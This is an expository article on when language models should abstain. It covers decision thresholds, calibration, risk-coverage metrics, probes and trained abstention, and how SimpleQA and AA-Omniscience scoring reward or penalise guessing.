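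Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive a more general rule that allows a separate value for each of the four cases (a correct or wrong answer, given or withheld). The rule depends on only two differences between these values, which are how much better it is to give a correct answer than to withhold it ($a$) and how much better it is to withhold a wrong answer than to give it ($b$). The system should answer when $p > b/(a+b)$. For example, if withholding a correct answer scores −1 instead of 0 because the user goes elsewhere, $a$ rises from 1 to 2. With $b = 3$, the required probability then falls from 75% to 60%.

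The rule doesn't depend on how hard a question is, so if the probabilities are right, the same threshold works for easy and hard questions. The probabilities fall below it more often on hard questions.

### When the scores are not probabilities

The rule assumes calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of the answers the system scores at 80% are correct. Suppose the system assigns 90% to a group of answers of which only 60% are correct. With a penalty of 3, it will give all of these answers, since 90% is above the 75% threshold, and lose an average of 0.6 points on each (0.6 − 0.4 × 3). If its scores are too low, it will withhold answers worth giving. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

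Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show how large the damage can be. They asked Qwen3-14B whether its own answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions were true, and used the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False" as the score. They released an answer only if its score exceeded a required probability $\tau$, set to 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in the other, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7. They then fitted a two-parameter correction on 500 other questions. The correction changed the scores but not their order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.779.

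| Averaged over both thresholds | Coverage | Selective risk | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Corrected scores | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |

(Terven and colleagues award $1-\tau$ points for a correct answer and $-\tau$ for a wrong one, which is the same scoring rule on a different scale.) Refusing every question would earn 0. With the raw scores, the system therefore did worse than one that never answers, although those scores ranked the answers just as well.

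Well-calibrated scores can also be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right and the system assigns every answer a 50% chance of being correct. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups answers by predicted probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of answers that are correct. The error here is zero, but every answer has the same score. Subramani and colleagues compare this with a system that assigns 75% to every correct answer and 25% to every wrong one. Its scores separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its calibration error is 0.25. This system would make no mistakes if the probability required to answer were 50%, but it would never answer if 90% were required.

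An operator who caps the risk doesn't need probabilities, only a ranking and some labeled answers. The method of Geifman and El-Yaniv sorts the labeled answers by confidence, tries a threshold and counts the errors among the answers it would give. From that count it computes an upper limit on the true risk. If the limit is below the cap it tries a looser threshold, otherwise a stricter one. With $k$ errors among $m$ answers, the limit is the value of $b$ that solves

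$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the system makes no errors on 100 labeled answers and $\delta$ is 0.001, the upper limit on the risk is 6.7%, so 100 answers are too few to guarantee a risk of 5% at that level of confidence. The full method is slightly stricter because it accounts for trying several thresholds.

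On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it classified all of them. With its error rate capped at 1%, it classified 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labeled ones, so it doesn't cover a detector calibrated on trivia and used on medical questions.

### Ten answers worked by hand

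Suppose a detector ranks ten answers from most to least trusted, and they turn out to be right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong. The table shows the effect of loosening the threshold so that the system gives one more answer at a time.

| Answers given | Newest answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0/1 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
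| 2 | Right | 20% | 0/2 = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Right | 30% | 0/3 = 0 | **3** | **3** |
| 4 | Wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 0.250 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.200 | **3** | 1 |
| 6 | Wrong | 60% | 2/6 = 0.333 | 2 | −2 |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 2/7 = 0.286 | **3** | −1 |
| 8 | Wrong | 80% | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2 | −4 |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 4/9 = 0.444 | 1 | −7 |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 5/10 = 0.500 | 0 | −10 |

With a penalty of 3, the best cut-off is after the third answer. With a penalty of 1, stopping after three, five or seven answers earns the same 3 points, because each extra pair adds one right and one wrong answer. An operator who also values coverage would choose seven, which gives the user five correct answers instead of three. These cut-offs were chosen in hindsight, whereas an operator has to choose one using earlier data and hope that the new answers are similar.

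Risk can fall as more answers are released. Releasing six answers would exceed a 30% cap on risk, but releasing seven would meet it, so an operator who stopped at the first violation would withhold more answers than necessary.

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) summarizes the whole curve in one number, and lower is better. For a finite list it is the average of the selective risks in the table:

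$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{10}\,(0+0+0+0.250+0.200+\dots+0.500) = 0.239$$

A perfect ranking would put all five correct answers first. Its area would be 0.177 rather than zero, because half the answers are wrong and the system has to give them all at full coverage. A random ranking has an expected risk of 0.5 at every coverage, so its expected area is also 0.5. The excess area is the detector's area minus the perfect ranking's area, here 0.062. Subtracting the perfect ranking's area removes the part that no detector could avoid, so the model's error rate matters less when comparing detectors.

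The AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that the detector orders correctly. Five right answers and five wrong ones make 25 pairs. The first three right answers rank above all five wrong ones, the fourth above four and the fifth above three, so the detector orders 22 of the 25 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.88.

### Why AUROC does not choose a detector

A second detector might rank ten answers as right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong. It also orders 22 of 25 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.88. With a penalty of 1, it scores 4 points at its best cut-off, after six answers, while the first detector scores 3. With a penalty of 3, it scores at most 2, while the first still scores 3. The better detector therefore depends on the penalty, which AUROC does not take into account. The first detector has the lower, and so better, area under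 the risk-coverage curve (0.239 against 0.256), but choosing it on that basis would be a mistake if the penalty is 1.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. For example, a detector might flag 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it withholds 350 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, and the score, with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, rises from 0 to 300. If only 100 are wrong, it withholds 70 wrong answers and 90 correct ones, and the score falls from 800 to 780. In the second case, the operator would do better without the detector at that threshold, even though its AUROC is the same in both cases.

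Selective risk can also mislead on its own, because a system can nearly always lower it by answering fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers only about 5% of all questions correctly, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare risk at matched coverage, adjusting one system's threshold until both answer the same number of questions.

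An operator who caps risk also needs to know whether the system will keep to the cap on new questions. Target calibration error measures this. The operator tunes the threshold to a target risk on one set of questions, measures the actual risk on another, and averages the gap between the two over a range of targets. If a threshold tuned for 10% risk produces 18% and one tuned for 20% produces 22%, the gaps are 8 and 2 points, so the target calibration error is 5 points.

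### Testing detectors at strict thresholds

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, used this measure to test semantic entropy and two similar signals that take less computation. They also trained a probe on the model's activations as it read the question, to predict whether its answer would be correct. They combined the probe's score with the entropy score using a logistic regression, which gives each a weight. They tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical questions and medical exam questions.

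Neither signal was always better. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81), but the probe did for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84). Many of Qwen's answers, including some wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of zero, and no threshold can separate answers with identical scores. The probe gave these answers different scores, often higher for the wrong ones.

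This matters most for an operator with a strict cap on risk. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy methods could not bring the risk below 15% without withholding nearly every answer. When Phillips and colleagues tuned them to stricter targets, the actual error rate stayed well above the target. Adding the probe brought it much closer. Across the other tests, the combination usually reduced both excess area and target calibration error, but it did not reliably help semantic entropy on medical exam questions, which were the hardest. The gains may be slightly overstated because Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same examples as the probe.

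Subramani and colleagues approached the problem from the penalty instead of the cap. Their measure, EURO, compares a detector's score with that of a perfect one at a required probability $\tau$:

$$\text{EURO}(\tau) = \frac{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{correct, given}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong, withheld}}}{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{correct}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

In the first ten-answer example, with a penalty of 3 and the cut-off after three answers, EURO is (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 5)/5 = 0.90. Subramani and colleagues average over all values of $\tau$ to get a single number, and also report separate averages for low, medium and high $\tau$.

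The ACUTE detectors are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Some read the average activation over the answer at one layer, and others read a compressed version of every layer. The main comparison is with a method that only recalibrates the model's own output probability. On MMLU, averaged over six models, the late-layer detector and the recalibrated probabilities both had a calibration error of 0.07, but at high values of $\tau$ the detector had a EURO of 0.80, against 0.74 for the recalibrated probabilities. On a test of whether models call software tools correctly, the detector was less well calibrated (0.07 against 0.02) but more useful, with an overall EURO of 0.87 against 0.78. Recalibration had moved most of the predictions toward the average success rate, which is safe but gives little information about any one answer. The activation-based detectors also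 needed little data. On tool calls with Gemma 3 12B, most versions did better after 25 training examples than the recalibration methods did after 1,000.

EURO also has a weakness, because a system earns credit for withholding wrong answers even if it withholds everything. In the ten-answer example, a system that never answered would score 0.75 with a penalty of 3. On summaries of scientific papers, every method scored 0.92 at high $\tau$, including the model's raw probabilities. These scores probably reflect how easy it is to do well on that task by abstaining, rather than how good the detectors were.

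A detector that is more accurate at its default threshold can perform worse at a strict one. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested language models that read a question, some documents and an answer, and judge whether the documents support the answer. These detectors write a verdict and are not probes, but the operator sets a threshold on their scores in the same way. One of them, Lynx-8B, was right 71.9% of the time when it judged directly and 83.0% when it reasoned first. With reasoning and its default threshold, it caught 82.9% of the unsupported answers but also flagged 17.3% of the supported ones. At a threshold strict enough to flag at most 1% of supported answers, it caught 35.4% of the unsupported ones with reasoning and 46.5% without.

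Reasoning made the detectors more certain, including when they were wrong. Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the verdict's probability. In a related test on unsafe requests, a model first rated a harmless request for a video script 9% likely to be unsafe, then 99% likely by the end of its reasoning. If a false alarm scores as high as a correct one, no threshold can separate them. The loss was smaller for the larger Lynx-70B (from 55.9% to 52.7%), and averaging the scores from both modes recovered most of the benefits of each.

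### Training a model to abstain or filtering its answers

A detector with a threshold does not change the answering model. The alternative is to train the model itself to say "I don't know", usually with reinforcement learning, which samples many responses from the model and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One such method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for an abstention. Two papers from October 2026 compare the two approaches, and their results at first seem to conflict.

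Zhang and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO, and tested each on three sets of factual questions. R-Tuning trains the model to label each answer as sure or unsure, and UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. They then used a linear probe to filter the original model's answers at the same coverage as each trained model. A third system, TAPS, first trained the model only to answer correctly and then applied a newly fitted probe. The table gives the selective risk averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

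| Compared at the coverage of | Trained to abstain | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

The filter on an unchanged model beat two of the three methods but lost to TruthRL by more than four points. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the risk $r$ at coverage $c$ into parts:

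$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions on questions that the original model got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of answers given. A filter can't change an answer, so its $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero. In the opening example of 100 questions, $r_0$ is 0.40, $c$ is 0.58 and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 30/42, which gives the same selective risk of 17%.

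TruthRL's $G_{\text{dis}}$ averaged 84.3%. Filtering the original model by semantic entropy reached 84.6%, so TruthRL was no better at choosing when to abstain. Filtering by asking the model whether its answer was true reached 74.8%, and filtering by the probability of its answer tokens reached 59.5%. TruthRL outperformed the best filter because it answered better, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1%. TAPS could therefore match TruthRL by training for accuracy and using a filter to decide when to abstain.

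TAPS did not consistently beat TruthRL. Across TruthRL's three reward settings, TAPS with a probe had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons and was ahead by 1.5 points on average. All of that lead came from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, where TAPS was ahead by 5.1 points. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse.

The filter has a clearer advantage in control, because an operator can move its threshold at any time. Changing how often a trained model abstains requires retraining, and even that worked poorly. When Zhang and colleagues varied TruthRL's reward for abstaining between −0.5 and 0.5, coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases had little consistent effect. Adding a filter to a model that already abstains can only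 lower coverage further, because the filter can't recover answers the model declined to give.

Terven and colleagues found less benefit from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, three times each, with prompts that stated the required probability. They also trained a selector, a separate adapted copy of the model that predicts from a question and an answer whether the answer is correct, and used it to filter the unchanged model's answers. The results below use the same 2,000 TriviaQA questions and two thresholds as before.

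| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the required probability | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of the four trained versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Corrected self-judgment as a filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector as a filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.043 |

The selector gave more answers than the simpler filter and made fewer errors. Most of the extra coverage came at the stricter threshold, where the simpler filter released two answers out of 2,000 (0.1%) and the selector released 20.9%. Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than the prompt alone did, but results for the four versions varied too much from run to run to say which worked best.

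The comparison was unequal because each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions, while the selector learned from four answers to each of 2,000. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 or 10,000 training questions per dataset, which may be one reason TruthRL did better in their tests. Terven and colleagues also identify a problem with the reward. On their scale, raising the required probability lowers the reward for every answer by the same amount, right or wrong. Training compares several responses to the same question, so the change cancels out if all of them are answers. The model can learn directly from the change only when some responses are abstentions.

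The filters did not carry over well to other questions. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the selector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the model's own judgment. But the selector lost an average of 0.012 points per question, so never answering would have scored higher. With the required probability of being correct set at 65%, only 54% of the answers it released were correct. Terven and colleagues had corrected the selector's scores on TriviaQA and applied the same correction to NQ-Open. Automatic grading explains part of the shortfall because it rejects some correct answers, but the average score was still slightly below zero after a partial human review.

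The case for training is stronger when the model must judge its ability before answering and can reason about it first. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger system. They measured macro F1, which averages performance on the two choices and is 1 if every choice is right. On mathematics, reinforcement learning reached 0.84 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.85 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for a probe on the question. The trained models wrote a rationale before choosing (about 150 tokens in one test), whereas the probe used only activations from the question. Its lower scores therefore don't show that the activations lacked the information needed to choose.

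Reinforcement learning barely changed the models' ability to solve problems. But after ordinary supervised training on the correct choice, six models kept on average only 34% of their original performance on mathematics and 20% on science. A probe does not change the model's performance.

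## Telling fewer wrong answers from more correct answers

A filter that withholds flagged answers never writes a new one. Suppose a model answers $C$ questions correctly and $W$ wrongly, and the filter withholds $F$ of the correct answers (false alarms) and $K$ of the wrong ones (caught errors). The numbers of correct and wrong answers that reach the user are then

$$C' = C - F, \qquad W' = W - K$$

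Because $F$ can't be negative, the number of correct answers can fall but can't rise, even with a perfect detector. In the opening example, where a model got 60 of 100 questions right, a perfect detector would withhold all 40 wrong answers and raise conditional accuracy to 100%, but the user would still have 60 correct answers.

Conditional accuracy is much easier to raise. It goes up whenever

$$\frac{K}{W} > \frac{F}{C}$$

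which means that the detector flags a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. The detector in the opening example flagged 75% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones, and conditional accuracy rose from 60% to 83%. A poor detector that flagged 25% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones would still raise it, from 60% to 62%. A rise in conditional accuracy therefore shows only that the detector beats chance at that threshold.

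The argument assumes that the filter withholds whole answers and that each answer gets one grade. Deleting one false sentence from a long reply could change its grade from wrong to right. The argument still holds for individual claims, because deleting a false claim doesn't increase the number of true ones.

### Sorting questions by what changed

To find out what an intervention did, a tester needs the outcome of each question with and without it. The table lists the six possible changes in outcome. The last column gives each change's effect on the score, where $L$ is again the penalty for a wrong answer.

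| Without | With | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Can a filter do this? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | None | 0 | −1 | Yes | $+L$ |
| Correct | None | −1 | 0 | Yes | $-1$ |
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 | No | $+(1+L)$ |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | +1 | No | $-(1+L)$ |
| None | Correct | +1 | 0 | No | $+1$ |
| None | Wrong | 0 | +1 | No | $-L$ |

The user gains a correct answer only when the output changes from wrong to correct or from no answer to correct. Both changes are gains whatever the penalty $L$ for a wrong answer. A change from wrong to no answer is a gain only to the extent that wrong answers do harm. It is worth nothing if $L$ is 0, and the same as nine new correct answers if $L$ is 9.

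Totals can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a system rewrites the 42 flagged answers in the opening example instead of withholding them. It corrects 9 of the 30 caught errors, turns 4 of the 12 false alarms into wrong answers, and leaves the rest as they were. The number of correct answers rises from 60 to 65, which is a real gain. But four users who would have had a correct answer now get a wrong one, and the totals don't show this. (A later section covers systems that generate corrections.)

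Models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so some questions will change outcome without any intervention. When testing a filter, a tester can avoid this problem by applying the filter to stored answers. When testing a system that writes new answers, the tester can run the original model a second time to see how much change to expect from chance alone.

### What the filter did on SimpleQA

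Obeso and colleagues tested five models on SimpleQA. Their system checked the detector's score for each token as the model generated it, and replaced the answer with an abstention as soon as any score passed the threshold.

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter cut Llama-3.3-70B's coverage from 76.1% to 19.1% (see the first section). For every 100 questions, it withheld about 45 wrong answers and about 12 correct ones, so about one in five of the withheld answers was correct.

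Most of the fall in errors came from answering fewer questions, which would have reduced errors without any detector. Withholding answers at random until coverage reached 19.1% would have left 5.3 correct answers and 13.8 wrong ones per 100 questions. At the same coverage, the detector left 4.3 more correct answers and 4.3 fewer wrong ones.

The table shows the same comparison for all five models. Counts are per 100 questions, and the last two columns give the range of penalties for which this filter is worth using.

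| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, if withheld at random | Filter beats no filter if $L$ is above | Silence beats filter if $L$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 5.3 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
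| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The two Llama models had almost the same conditional accuracy with the filter on (48.8% for the smaller and 50.4% for the larger). But the smaller model answered only 2.2% of the questions, so it gave about one correct answer per 100 questions, compared with nearly ten for the larger one. The smaller model had already declined about 90% of the questions before filtering.

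The filter improves the score when the points it saves on wrong answers exceed the points it loses on correct ones:

$$L\,(W - W') > C - C'$$

For Llama-3.3-70B, the filter removes 11.6 correct answers and 45.4 wrong ones, so it raises the score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a quarter of the credit for a correct one. A system that never answers scores 0, and the filtered system scores lower than that when $L\,W' > C'$. With 9.6 correct answers and 9.5 wrong ones left, this happens when the penalty exceeds about 1.02.

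At a penalty of 3, the filtered system would lose about 19 points per 100 questions. An operator facing that penalty would need a stricter threshold, which would change both limits. The range in the table applies only to the threshold of 0.5.

The detectors' scores were clearly too low on SimpleQA. An answer passed if none of its tokens scored above 0.5, so if the scores were accurate probabilities, every passing answer would be more than 50% likely to be correct. But accuracy among the passing answers only just reached 50% for the best of the five models, and for Qwen-2.5-7B, 89% of them were wrong.

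Obeso and colleagues say that meaningfully reducing hallucinations also removes about half of the correct answers. This fits the two Llama models and Mistral, which lost between 46% and 55%. The losses were larger for the models that had the fewest correct answers to begin with, at 61% for Gemma and 71% for Qwen.

### How SimpleQA counts abstentions

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a ChatGPT model assigns the test's three grades by comparing each response with the reference answer. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or websites disagree about the answer.

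A 3% grading error rate hardly affects plain accuracy, but it greatly lowers a score that penalizes wrong answers heavily. Suppose a model knows every answer, but the grader marks 3 of its 100 answers wrong because the questions are faulty. If each correct answer earns 1 point, the model scores 94 when a wrong answer loses 1 point and 70 when it loses 9.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned version of SimpleQA with 1,000 prompts. Its developers filtered and modified the original set to correct a tilt toward certain topics and question formats, and improved the instructions for the grading model. Models answer without search or other tools, so the test measures the knowledge they have stored. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both the original and the cleaned version, ahead of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

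The usual summary score for both tests is the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and conditional accuracy. With $c$ correct answers, $a$ answers given and $n$ questions, it works out to

$$F = \frac{2c}{n + a}$$

The F-score gives a little credit for abstaining, because a wrong answer increases $a$ and an abstention doesn't. One more answer with probability $p$ of being correct adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever $p$ is above $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 80% gains from guessing when its answer has more than a 40% chance of being correct, and one with an F-score of 20% gains when the chance is above 10%. This threshold is lower for models with lower scores and never exceeds 50%.

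For Llama-3.3-70B, the filter lowered the F-score from 24% to 16%. The withheld answers were correct 20% of the time, above the break-even point of 12%, so by this measure the model should have given them. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the same filter raised the score from −34 to just above 0 per 100 questions. The F-score also fell for the other four models, so a developer tuning a system for F-score would have switched this filter off.

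### Why tests can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then after pretraining the model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays, according to their analysis.

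Their proof turns the model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges statements. Whatever makes true statements hard to tell from false ones therefore makes the model produce errors, even if its training text contained none. The bound applies to models that reproduce the patterns of their training text well, and not to a model that always replies "I don't know".

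The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by giving abstentions no credit, so even a wild guess is worth making. A random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which is worth 0.003 points on average. A penalty of only 0.003 points for wrong answers would cancel this advantage.

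"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Repeated sampling would have caught this error because the answers disagree, but an accuracy test would have scored each attempt no lower than a refusal.

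Suppose one model answers only when it knows, and a second is identical except that it always guesses when unsure. The second will rank higher on any test that counts only correct answers, because some of its guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but graders following its instructions might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

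In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem with two OpenAI models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card lists as o4-mini's successor. The first three columns below show the models' SimpleQA results, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Conditional accuracy | Score, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
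| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |

The older model is two percentage points more accurate, but it scores lower than the newer model once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. The newer model also has a higher F-score (30% versus 24%), so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing a harsh penalty.

The newer model answers the questions itself rather than filtering o4-mini's answers, so it may have corrected some of o4-mini's errors and declined some questions that o4-mini got right. To produce the same totals, a filter on o4-mini's answers would have had to catch 49 of its 75 wrong answers (65% recall) while withholding only 2 of its 24 correct ones (8% false alarms). The detector on Llama-3.3-70B caught 83% of that model's wrong answers but also flagged 55% of its correct ones. Both OpenAI models are now well out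 of date, but the comparison still shows that a new model can cut errors while losing a much smaller share of correct answers than this detector did.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and would lose $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This is the previous section's threshold rule restated as a way to score the test. (The paper gives the penalty for a target of 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some school examinations have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the SAT, an American college admissions test.

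*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding explicit confidence targets to the main benchmarks, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test when every other test rewards guessing. Stating the target, and therefore the penalty for a wrong answer, also makes the comparison between models fairer. If the penalty is secret, one model may do best at a low penalty and another at a high one, so the ranking depends on which value the testers picked. If testers state the penalty, a single model can adapt to each value and do best at all of them. Testers could check whether a model adapts by comparing its correct and wrong answers across several targets.

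### AA-Omniscience and the rankings it changes

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that penalizes wrong answers, built by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were too easy or ambiguous. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and state that abstaining is better than being wrong.

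A grading model sorts the responses into four groups instead of three. The extra group is for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the test reports three numbers:

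$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index is the penalized score with $L = 1$, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 at its high setting and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Based on the published rates, GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and Claude about 31, so GPT-5's index was about −10 despite its higher accuracy.

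The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator includes only wrong answers and abstentions. Withholding a correct answer adds an abstention to that denominator, so a false alarm lowers the rate. Calculated from the SimpleQA results for Llama-3.3-70B, the rate is 70% without the filter and 10% with it. Withholding the same number of answers at random would lower it to about 15%, so most of the apparent improvement would not require a detector.

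A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it answers very few questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in August 2026, at 1%. It presumably declined nearly every question.

The test now has a second version, with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before and the two versions aren't comparable. The index is now called the net score. Two of the leading models swap places depending on the measure:

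| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high setting) | about 59% | about 5% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model but came third on net score, where Gemini 4 Carbon came first. Claude gave about nine more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini, and about 17 more wrong ones. (Gemini's shares of correct and wrong answers are calculated from its net score and its hallucination rate of 11%.) The two would tie at a penalty of roughly 0.5 per wrong answer. Someone who can easily check answers might therefore prefer Claude, while Gemini might be the better choice for someone who has to act on them unchecked.

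Ranking by hallucination rate gives a third winner, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy must be below about 49%. The rankings sometimes agree, as in August 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led the first version on both accuracy (65%) and the index (43).

Between two successive Gemini models, wrong answers fell sharply while correct answers barely changed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 13. By March 2026, Artificial Analysis's leaderboard listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33, even though its accuracy was 55%, one point below its predecessor's. The newer model must have given around 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions while getting about as many right. No published filter on SimpleQA comes close to that, but this change happened inside the model, and the totals don't show how Google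 made it.

### Objections to the argument about incentives

Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy-only tests reward guessing, but this doesn't establish how much of the guessing in real models comes from the tests. Models whose developers all faced much the same benchmarks behave very differently. On SimpleQA, before any filter, Llama-3.1-8B attempted 10% of the questions, Mistral-Small-24B 30% and Qwen-2.5-7B 79%. OpenAI's own newer model abstained on half the questions while nearly all the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. The present scoring probably does encourage guessing, but it doesn't determine how much a model guesses, since developers can evidently train for abstention under it.

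Stating a confidence target may also not be enough. The AA-Omniscience prompt already includes an instruction to abstain when unsure, but at launch GPT-5 still gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 81% of the questions it didn't get right. In the tests by Terven and colleagues, Qwen3-14B scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question, although its prompt stated the required confidence. These results don't refute the proposal, which concerns what developers train for rather than how prompts are worded. But Zhang and colleagues found that even changing the reward for abstaining during training usually had little effect on coverage.

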